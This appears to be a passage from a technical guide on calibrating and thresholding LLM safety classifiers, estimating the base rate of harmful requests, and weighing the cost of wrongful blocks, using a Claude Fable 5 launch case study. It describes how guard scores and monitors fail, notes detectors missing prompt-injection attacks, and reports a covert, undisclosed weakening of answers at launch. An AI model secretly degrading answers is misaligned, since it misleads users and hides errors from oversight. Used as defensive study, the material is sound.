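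Guards that reason in writing before giving a verdict have a more serious problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares such a guard with one that outputs only a label, which had an ECE of 4.3%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of items a score of practically 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false-positive rate was capped at 1%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that the probability of a harmful verdict rose steadily as models reasoned and came close to 1 even when the item was benign.

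Some interfaces don't provide token probabilities, but one can still ask the model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six general-purpose models Hu tested, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at picking out likely errors.

### Three ways to rescale the scores

Temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration all adjust a guard's scores without changing the guard itself. They are easiest to compare in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p, written logit(p), are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and a score of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. For a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the log-odds are u − s, the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit.

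| Method | New log-odds | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | old log-odds / T | Labelled examples |
| Contextual calibration | old log-odds − log-odds for a blank input | None |
| Batch calibration | old log-odds − logit(mean score in the batch) | A batch of unlabelled requests |

Liu and colleagues tried all three. The next table shows the average ECE in percent, with prompts before the slash and responses after it.

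| Guard | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 / 22.7 | 26.3 / 19.4 | 25.8 / 19.1 | 29.1 / 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 / 23.2 | 22.2 / 20.5 | 20.0 / 30.2 | 24.1 / 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 / 24.0 | 16.1 / 22.0 | 15.4 / 30.6 | 21.3 / 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 / 26.1 | 22.8 / 24.2 | 21.7 / 19.0 | 29.5 / 23.3 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 / 19.4 | 21.7 / 18.9 | 21.8 / 20.0 | 28.7 / 22.1 |
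| WildGuard | 14.4 / 18.8 | 14.0 / 18.3 | 24.1 / 20.8 | 21.3 / 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – / 28.0 | – / 26.2 | – / 38.4 | – / 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – / 17.8 | – / 14.6 | – / 26.5 | – / 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – / 11.4 | – / 14.5 | – / 33.3 | – / 14.6 |

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a constant T, chosen to minimise log loss on labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 3, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.79. Liu and colleagues chose T on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, but raised it for MD-Judge, which was not overconfident before scaling. Scaling made little difference on prompts.

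Choosing T on data similar to the test data worked better. Choosing it on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on that dataset's test prompts from 20.5% to 16.4%, while the T chosen on XSTest lowered it only to 20.4%. On responses, the WildGuardMix T lowered the model's ECE from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the XSTest T raised it to 13.0%.

Hu got larger gains with general-purpose models. One temperature per model, between 2.7 and 9.0, cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu chose each temperature on a random half of the test items and measured ECE on the other half, so both halves came from the same distribution. An operator who chooses the temperature on a benchmark and applies it to live traffic is closer to what Liu and colleagues tested.

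**Contextual calibration** assumes that a guard should give a blank input a 50% probability of being harmful, and treats any deviation from that as bias. WildGuard, for example, gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. The method therefore adds about 5.3 to all of WildGuard's log-odds of harm, which turns a score of 0.005 into 0.5.

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it lowered the average ECE for every guard except WildGuard. But that average covers seven benchmarks, including two that contain only harmful prompts, where anything that raises scores lowers ECE. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on those two but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation and from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are benign. Without the two all-harmful benchmarks, contextual calibration lowers the average ECE for only two of the six guards.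 On responses, it made calibration worse for seven of the nine guards.

**Batch calibration** estimates the bias from the guard's mean score on a batch of unlabelled requests. It raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. Liu and colleagues suspect label shift caused this, since the share of harmful items varies so much between the datasets.

Batch calibration always gives 0.5 to a request whose score equals the batch's mean score, as if the batch were balanced. When Liu and colleagues applied it to two all-harmful datasets, using each as a batch, the method pulled down scores that were rightly high. WildGuard's ECE rose from 4.4% to 25.2% on one and from 6.3% to 30.6% on the other, while on the five mixed datasets it changed by at most 4 points. On live traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the method would raise scores that are rightly low. If the mean score were 0.01, it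 would turn a score of 0.01 into 0.5.

Training is another option. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training guards to give consistent scores to paraphrases, which also improved their calibration.

### What rescaling can't change

Dividing log-odds by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the order of the scores. The ROC curve therefore stays the same, so none of these methods can improve the trade-off between missed harmful requests and blocked benign ones. They only change which threshold produces each operating point.

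Temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, which scaling leaves at 0. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) gives the example of Prompt Guard 2, a prompt-injection detector whose missed attacks had a mean score of about 0.01. Temperature scaling made these scores less extreme, but the detector still missed the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Rescaling also can't separate requests that have the same score, so it doesn't help with a reasoning guard that scores nearly everything 0 or 1.

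Temperature scaling has a further limitation. If only 30% of the requests that score 0.9 are harmful, no temperature will help, because none can bring a score of 0.9 below 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it fits a constant as well as a slope:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling where the constant b is 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Including the constant can greatly reduce calibration error. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examines small models that state their own confidence. On one set of questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

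Isotonic regression, which fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, reduced ECE about as much as Platt scaling. But it cut the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all. For a guard, fewer distinct scores would mean fewer thresholds to choose from.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a guard's scores are now calibrated on a balanced benchmark, so 90% of the prompts with a score of 0.90 are harmful. On live traffic, the share will be much lower. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a request with a particular score is harmful:

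odds = (frequency of the score among harmful requests / frequency among benign requests) × π / (1 − π)

Under label shift, the ratio of frequencies stays the same and only π / (1 − π) changes. If the base rate of the calibration set is π₀, one can therefore divide the old odds by π₀ / (1 − π₀) and multiply them by π / (1 − π). In log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds − logit(π₀) + logit(π)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) derives the base-rate correction for any number of classes. The usual reference for the correction is Saerens and colleagues (2002), who also proposed a way to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled data.

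For a score of 0.90 on a balanced set, the old log-odds are 2.20 and logit(π₀) is 0. At a base rate of 1%, logit(π) is −4.60, so the new log-odds are −2.40 and the probability of harm is about 0.083. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probability is about 0.009.

| Calibrated score on a balanced set | Probability of harm at a 1% base rate | Probability of harm at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
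| 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Correcting for a new base rate adds the same constant to every score's log-odds, so it doesn't change the ranking or the available operating points. It does let the operator choose a threshold for the corrected scores based on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative.

One can also solve the formula for the original score to find a threshold. To flag requests with at least a 10% chance of being harmful when the base rate is 0.1%, the threshold on the original calibrated scores must be about 0.991.

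When harm is rare, the useful thresholds are very close to 1 on the balanced scale, where small calibration errors have large effects. If 98% of the requests scored 0.99 are harmful instead of 99%, the corrected probability at a base rate of 0.1% is 4.7% instead of 9.0%. This one-percentage-point error would barely affect ECE and would be hard to detect, since among 500 benchmark prompts with that score there would be 10 benign ones instead of 5.

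Overconfidence has an even larger effect, so calibration has to come before the correction. Suppose a guard needs a temperature of 3 and gives a request a score of 0.999. If the operator corrects that score for a base rate of 0.1% without temperature scaling, the probability of harm comes out at 50%, compared with 1% if the operator applies temperature scaling first.

### When the guard's own base rate is unknown

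The correction needs scores calibrated on a set with a known base rate, π₀, and the scores of an off-the-shelf guard usually aren't. The share of harmful items in the guard's training data is hard to use as π₀ because, as Lek and colleagues note, guards learn from mixtures of datasets with different shares, some of them unpublished. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) points out that general-purpose models have no training set for the task they are prompted to do, which applies to those prompted to act as guards.

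Guessing π₀ is risky because the corrected probability depends heavily on it. At a base rate of 0.1%, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a 3.5% probability of harm if π₀ is 20%, 0.9% if it is 50%, and 0.3% if it is 74%. Even a published training mix would not be enough to determine π₀, because the guard's scores may not be calibrated on that mix.

LLaDA-Guard is designed to avoid the problem. It hides parts of the text and measures how well a language model can fill them in, once with the label "unsafe" and once with the label "safe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods estimates the log of the frequency ratio in Bayes' theorem. In principle, an operator only has to add logit(π) to this difference. But the likelihoods are approximations, and Lek and colleagues tested the guard's calibration only under the assumption that both classes are equally common.

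For other guards, the simplest solution is to recalibrate the scores on a labelled set. π₀ is then the share of harmful items in that set, and the guard's training mix no longer matters. Platt scaling is a better choice than temperature scaling. Sipka and colleagues report earlier findings that base-rate corrections work poorly after temperature scaling alone, possibly because it leaves systematic biases in the probabilities. In those findings, adding a constant for each class improved the results. With two classes, temperature scaling with these constants amounts to Platt scaling.

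Scores can also be corrected without π₀. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) does this for medical predictions, using a labelled pilot sample from the new setting. It adds the same constant to all log-odds so that the mean score equals the share of positives in the sample. A guard would need a large sample, because 1,000 requests at a base rate of 0.1% contain only about one harmful request.

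An operator who already has an estimate of π could instead adjust the scores so that their mean on unlabelled traffic equals that estimate. Heiser and colleagues describe a theorem showing that this kind of adjustment reduces log loss under any type of shift, provided that the class shares are exactly right and the mean doesn't already match. In their experiments, approximate shares often worked too. But a lower average loss doesn't ensure that the scores near the threshold are right, because nearly all the requests in the average are benign.

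Iqbal and colleagues tested a substitute for π₀ that needs no labels, the model's mean prediction on a set of examples. The correction is theoretically justified only if the model is calibrated, because otherwise its mean prediction may not equal the true share of harmful examples. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev had an ECE of 27.9% before any shift. Under simulated shifts, the correction with this substitute lowered Jev's ECE by 1.8 points, while recalibration on labelled data lowered it far more. The simulated shifts were mild compared with going from a balanced benchmark to traffic that is 0.1% harmful.

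Finally, the correction assumes pure label shift. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, includes a case where a classifier found none of the highest-risk items in a new data source. Correcting for that source's true base rate left recall at zero because the inputs were different. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) notes that curated prompts can differ a lot from real chatbot traffic. If an operator calibrates on XSTest, which has deliberately tricky benign prompts, the corrected scores will probably understate how likely high-scoring requests in ordinary traffic are to be harmful.

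## Estimating how often harmful requests occur in a deployment

An operator needs the base rate of harmful requests to calculate a safety classifier's precision or correct its scores, and usually doesn't know it. Published figures give a rough idea of how common harmful requests are, but they measure different things under different policies. To estimate the rate for a specific product, the operator has to label a sample of its traffic or infer the rate from the classifier's scores.

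### Published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for signs of mental distress, as defined by OpenAI's own taxonomies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) counted ChatGPT answers that contained content OpenAI disallows. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians look for suicide and self-harm content in conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot.

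| Source | What counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs of suicidal ideation or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| Williams and colleagues | Disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.4 | Model answers | 0.11% |
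| Williams and colleagues | Disallowed content on violent wrongdoing from GPT-5.4 | Model answers | 0.016% |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 0.08% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Suicide or self-harm content | Conversations | 1.0% |

None of these figures measures the share of requests that break a usage policy. For example, someone who writes about suicidal thoughts may not have asked for anything forbidden. The nine main categories reported by Williams and colleagues add up to about 0.27% of answers, if no answer belongs to more than one. Their figures leave out harmful requests that the model refused, so the base rate among requests is probably higher. Their sample also excludes business and API traffic.

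The estimated rate depends heavily on the unit and the definition used. For psychosis or mania, the weekly rate per user is seven times the rate per message, and the per-message rate is the relevant one for a guard that scores messages. In Anthropic's study, mild cases were at least 20 times as common as severe ones. The rate also varied by topic, from almost zero for software development to about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle.

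Other published numbers are harder to use. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but one account may have sent a single harmful request or thousands, and some bans may be for using Claude from an unsupported region. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source of complete data on how many conversations US users have with chatbots about suicide or self-harm.

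Public chat logs are an alternative, but their users are unusual. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a chatbot demo and a site for comparing models, with every message labeled by OpenAI's moderation classifier. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), people in these sessions are testing the models, and adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. The share of flagged messages therefore probably overestimates the rate of harmful requests in an ordinary product, and it also includes the classifier's mistakes. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared another log, WildChat, with Microsoft's Bing Copilot traffic and found that WildChat over-represents heavy, proficient users.

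WildChat can still give a rough idea of some rates. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used OpenAI models to generate new answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and counted 19 kinds of failure. On average, the rates were within a factor of about three of those in production, but they were much further off for failures linked to agentic work, such as lying about tool use. The study measured model failures, so it doesn't show that WildChat predicts how often users make harmful requests.

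### Labelling a random sample

The simplest way to estimate a base rate is to sample requests at random, have people label them under the product's policy, and take the fraction labeled harmful. The requests should be sampled in the same units the classifier acts on. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly. Sampling conversations first and then one turn from each would give too little weight to turns in long conversations.

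Estimating the base rate takes many labels when harmful requests are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 requests contain about 10 harmful ones. If reviewers find exactly 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value takes about 96 harmful requests, which requires about 96,000 labels. Stamatis and colleagues needed far fewer labels because their base rate was higher, but their 6 positive conversations out of 600 still give an interval from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

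### Sampling more heavily at high scores

Most labels in a random sample go to requests that are obviously benign. An operator can get more from the same effort by sorting traffic into bands by guard score, labelling a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and then weighting each band by its share of traffic:

base rate = sum over bands of (band's share of traffic × harmful share of the band's labelled requests)

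Here is an invented example with 12,000 labels, in which the guard flags the top two bands.

| Score band | Share of traffic | Labelled | Harmful | Harmful share | Contribution to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2% | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.060% |
| Middle | 3.8% | 1,500 | 12 | 0.8% | 0.030% |
| Low | 96% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.010% |

The estimated base rate is 0.10%. Without the weights, it would be 163 out of 12,000, or 1.4%. Weighting also made a large difference in Hicke and Tomlinson's study, in which two people checked a language model's labels on a sample that over-represented rare labels. One agreed with 52% of the labels and the other with 39%. After the sample was weighted to match real traffic, the estimated agreement was 72% and 81%.

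The scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work. A poor guard makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the operator labels a random sample of requests from every band.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band. Suppose reviewers had labeled 10,000 of its requests and found none harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of the band could be harmful, which is also about 0.03% of all traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is roughly 30% of all harmful requests, so the guard's recall could be as low as 70%. Lowering that upper bound from 30% to 5% would take about 60,000 labels.

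A second detector can help find harmful requests in the low band. Stamatis and colleagues ran a language-model judge on 20,000 conversations. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's classifier had not, and confirmed suicide or self-harm content in 80 of them. But two detectors can miss the same things. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and the classifier didn't flag the user's later messages written only in that code. To estimate how much both detectors miss, the operator still has to label a random sample of the requests that neither one flagged.

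### Working backwards from the flag rate

Counting flags avoids the expense of labeling requests. However, using the flag rate as the base rate, which González and colleagues call "classify and count", doesn't work when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example guard with 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate flags 4.1% of traffic, so the estimate would be about 41 times the true rate.

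If the operator knows the guard's recall (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), the flag-rate identity can be solved for the base rate:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers.

The formula is fragile when the base rate is low, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With a flag rate of 4.1% and a recall of 90%:

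| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 3.8% | 0.35% |
| 4.0% | 0.12% |
| 4.2% | −0.12% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that both error rates usually have to come from a labelled calibration set. With 10,000 benign requests, the 95% margin on a 4% false-positive rate is about 0.4 percentage points, several times the base rate. Estimating a base rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 points would take about 5 million benign requests. Errors in recall matter much less. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, the 0.12% estimate would rise only to 0.13%.

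The operator can't estimate the false-positive rate from the same flag rate, because to bound the false-positive rate that way, the operator would already need an upper limit on the base rate.

A higher threshold makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. Suppose the guard then has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, so it flags 0.06% of traffic at a base rate of 0.1%. If the operator wrongly assumes a false-positive rate of 0.015%, the estimate is 0.09%, only a tenth too low. An error in the assumed recall now matters more, since assuming 40% instead of 50% raises the estimate to 0.125%. The operator can use a different threshold for estimation than for blocking.

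The estimate needs a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculates such an interval for a model that judges whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the two error rates from the range consistent with the calibration data. For a safety classifier, one could resample user accounts instead of papers, because requests from the same account tend to be alike.

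When the flag rate is below the false-positive rate, the same study sets the estimate to zero. This means only that the method couldn't detect any harm, not that there was none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the formula indiscriminately. The variance of the estimate grows with 1/J², where J is recall minus the false-positive rate. Other things being equal, the variance is over four times as high for a guard with a J of 0.4 as for one with a J of 0.86.

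### Expectation-maximisation

A score just above the threshold and a score of 0.999 count equally toward the flag rate. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens and colleagues proposed for this problem in 2002, uses the value of every score. It starts with a batch of unlabelled traffic, scored by a classifier that was calibrated on a set with base rate π₀.

1. Guess that the base rate π of the traffic is π₀.
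2. Correct every score for the current guess, using the log-odds correction from the previous section.
3. Take the mean of the corrected scores as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The result is the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely. Suppose the example guard gives only two scores, one for flagged requests and one for the rest, and the operator calibrates them on a balanced set. If the true base rate of the traffic is 0.1%, the guesses go from 50% to 13%, 4.6%, 2.6% and 1.8%, and eventually reach 0.1%. The guesses change very slowly near the end, so an operator who stops once the change is less than 0.01 percentage points gets an estimate of about 0.28%, nearly three times the true rate.

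If the classifier outputs only two possible scores, EM gives the same estimate as the flag-rate formula, except that it gives zero when the formula gives a negative number. EM does better only when the scores carry more information than the verdicts, for example when nearly all requests scored above 0.999 are harmful.

EM assumes pure label shift and well-calibrated scores. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere note in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) that EM is guaranteed to find the true rate only if the probabilities are right for every class, and that weaker forms of calibration are not enough. They also cite evidence that the model's mean score on the calibration set works better as π₀ than the actual share of positives. A guard's scores must be calibrated on ordinary benign traffic, because a small excess of high scores there looks the same as a small amount of harm.

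### Black-box shift estimation

Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, doesn't need calibrated scores. Sipka and colleagues describe the method for any number of classes. It works as follows for a guard.

1. On a labelled set, measure what share of all items falls into each of the four cells (flagged or not, harmful or benign).
2. On unlabelled traffic, measure the flag rate.
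3. Find one weight for harmful items and one for benign items that make the labelled set's flag rate match the traffic's.
4. Multiply the labelled set's base rate by the harmful weight to get the base rate of the traffic.

On a balanced set, the example guard flags harmful items that make up 45% of the set and benign items that make up 2%. It lets through harmful items that make up 5% and benign items that make up 48%. If it flags 4.086% of the traffic, the two equations are:

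0.45 × harmful weight + 0.02 × benign weight = 0.04086
0.05 × harmful weight + 0.48 × benign weight = 0.95914

The solution gives harmful items a weight of 0.002 and benign items a weight of 1.998. Harmful items make up 50% of the labeled set, so the estimated base rate is 0.002 × 50%, or 0.1%. With two classes and one threshold, this method is equivalent to the flag-rate formula and just as fragile. It assumes label shift and requires the guard to flag harmful and benign items at different rates. A variant uses the guard's mean scores instead of its verdicts.

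Like the flag-rate formula, it can give negative estimates. Sipka and colleagues describe a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes but assigns every item in a new batch to the first class. The resulting estimates are 133% of the batch for the first class and −33% for the other. They propose choosing the most likely shares between 0 and 100%. For a guard with one threshold, that amounts to replacing negative estimates with zero.

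### What comparisons have found

Zhang and colleagues report that in earlier studies EM consistently beat black-box estimation when researchers first calibrated the scores with a constant for each class. Developers of newer methods report beating EM. Sipka and colleagues' method did so in most of their tests, and Wen, Betken and Hang (2023), in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation*, report that theirs beat both EM and black-box methods. Zhang and colleagues' method beat EM on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

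These results are weak evidence about which method is best for a guard. Most come from image datasets with many classes, and each paper's results favour the method it introduces. The method from Zhang and colleagues ends by assigning each item to its most likely class and counting the items in each class. If harmful requests are so rare that no request has a corrected probability of harm above 50%, the method would estimate a base rate of zero.

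A bigger problem is that live traffic usually differs from the calibration set in more than its base rate. González and colleagues tested six methods under several kinds of shift. Many that performed well under label shift performed badly under other shifts, and none performed well under all of them. If the example guard's false-positive rate is 4.0% on the calibration set but 4.2% on live traffic, because users ask more security questions, the flag-rate formula would estimate a true base rate of 0.1% as 0.33%. More traffic would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error. A labelled sample from the deployment is therefore a better basis for a threshold than any of these methods.

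### Reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers, like classifiers, produce false positives. Suppose they label 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and wrongly mark 1% of the benign ones as harmful. The 999 false positives would raise the estimated base rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. By comparison, missing 10 of the 100 harmful requests would lower the estimate by only 0.01 percentage points.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule this out. Two reviewers who each marked a random 1% of requests as harmful would agree on 98% of them.

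Reviewers mark few requests as harmful, so a second person can check all of them. If the second reviewer also wrongly marks 1% of benign requests as harmful, and the errors are independent, the 999 false positives fall to about 10. But both reviewers are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous requests, so the policy needs written rules for such cases. In the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third psychologist decided the other 11.

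Labeling mistakes distort the estimate most in the low-scoring band, because each label there has the most weight. In the example with three bands, one low-band request wrongly marked as harmful adds about 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the estimate. A 1% error rate in that band would add nearly one percentage point.

Language models make labelling cheaper, but their false positives can also inflate the estimated rate. The judge in the Ash study flagged all 6 positive conversations in the random sample and 5 of the 594 others, so 5 of its 11 flags were wrong. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.1%, about 89% would be wrong. Published rates that rely on automated graders can have this bias too. Williams and colleagues found disallowed extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 of every 100,000 answers, those errors would account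 for almost half of that rate.

### Bursts of attacks

A base rate is an average over some period, but harmful requests may not arrive evenly within that period. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes organised operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, influence operations and fraud. One such operation could send many requests in a short time.

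Suppose a product gets a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and one day an attacker's script adds 20,000 harmful ones. The base rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1% that day, but the average over a 30-day month is only 0.17%. If the example guard caught the script's requests as often as other harmful ones, its precision would rise from 2.2% to 32% that day. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the guard would also lower its recall.

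Bursts of benign traffic lower the base rate in the same way. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in WildChat from prompts that reused templates for tasks such as translation. They excluded all data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these spikes.

An operator should therefore draw samples from many days, estimate the rate for ordinary days and attacks separately, and record how many accounts the harmful requests come from. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the day of the attack would contain about 206 harmful ones, about 196 of them from the script. A standard confidence interval assumes that the requests are independent, but those 196 mostly reflect one attacker's behaviour.

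Estimates also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of unwanted model behaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent traffic. In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) describe a version of EM that updates its estimate with each new item. They show that the faster such a method reacts to a burst of harmful requests, the noisier its estimates are on ordinary days.

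## What wrongly blocked requests cost

At a base rate of 0.1%, the example guard blocks about 44 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm each wrong block does, which varies with how the system handles flagged requests and who sent them.

Wrongly blocking a request harms the user most directly, since they lose an answer or the time it takes to get one elsewhere. Operators have more support work and lose customers. If a profession's ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to block, nearly everyone in that profession may lose the tool at once. That happened to biologists in June 2026, when Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked.

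### How the response to a flag changes the cost

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Complaints and lost use |
| Reroute to a weaker model | An answer that may be worse | Running a second model |
| Warning | An interruption and an implied accusation | Little, but a warning also stops few attackers |
| Human review | A wait, and a stranger reads the request | Reviewers' time |
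| Silently weakened answer | A worse answer with no sign that it is worse | Lost trust, and few reports of errors |

The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with blocked questions rerouted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 93% with rerouting and 56% without it, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions after the guard blocked them from Fable 5, and rerouting did not reduce accuracy on those questions.

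Rerouting probably lowers performance more on long tasks, where the stronger model has more of an advantage. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the weaker model may explain only part of the gap.

What happens to a flagged request depends on the product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Anthropic's own apps switch models by default. On the API, which other companies use to build products, a blocked request gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback. Some wrong blocks also cost money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, but it does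 not charge for those that its cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage.

Human review takes a lot of time when harmful requests are rare. At two minutes each, the 40,860 requests that the example guard flags out of a million would take about 1,360 hours to review.

Anthropic briefly used the last response in the table. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, at launch, Fable 5 gave weaker help with some work on building advanced AI models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, it apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Wrongly flagged users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about, so the operator doesn't get the complaints that would have revealed the error.

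### How small rates add up over a session

If a guard has a false-positive rate f on each request and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n benign requests is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of f = 0.1% and n = 50 harmless requests, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 4.9%. Over 1,000 requests, which a heavy user might send in a month, the chance is 63%. At the example guard's false-positive rate of 4%, it is 87% after 50 requests. To keep the chance below 1% in a 50-request session, the guard would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%.

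Wrongful blocks cluster on particular users. A nurse or a security engineer asks about the same subjects every day, so a classifier that wrongly blocks one of their requests will probably wrongly block others. Wrongful blocks also recur within a conversation. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the user switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another block.

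Suppose 10,000 people each send 50 benign requests, and the guard wrongly blocks 500 of the 500,000 requests, or 0.1%. If the errors fall at random, about 490 people have at least one request blocked, most of them only one. If all the errors fall on 50 biologists, only 0.5% of users are affected, but each biologist has 10 of their 50 requests blocked. The false-positive rate is the same in both cases. An operator therefore needs to count false blocks per user as well as per request, and look at the worst-affected users rather than the average.

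### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of approved organisations. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). A flagged request went to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and the user got a notice. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons-related questions. It widened the block to most of biology and chemistry because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because the new model was better at real laboratory problems.

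Some of the blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. The classifiers block these too, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The other sessions, fewer than 5%, include correct blocks as well as wrong ones. The rate per request also depends on how long the sessions were. If flags were independent, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.1% of requests were flagged in sessions of 50 requests, but about 1% in sessions of five.

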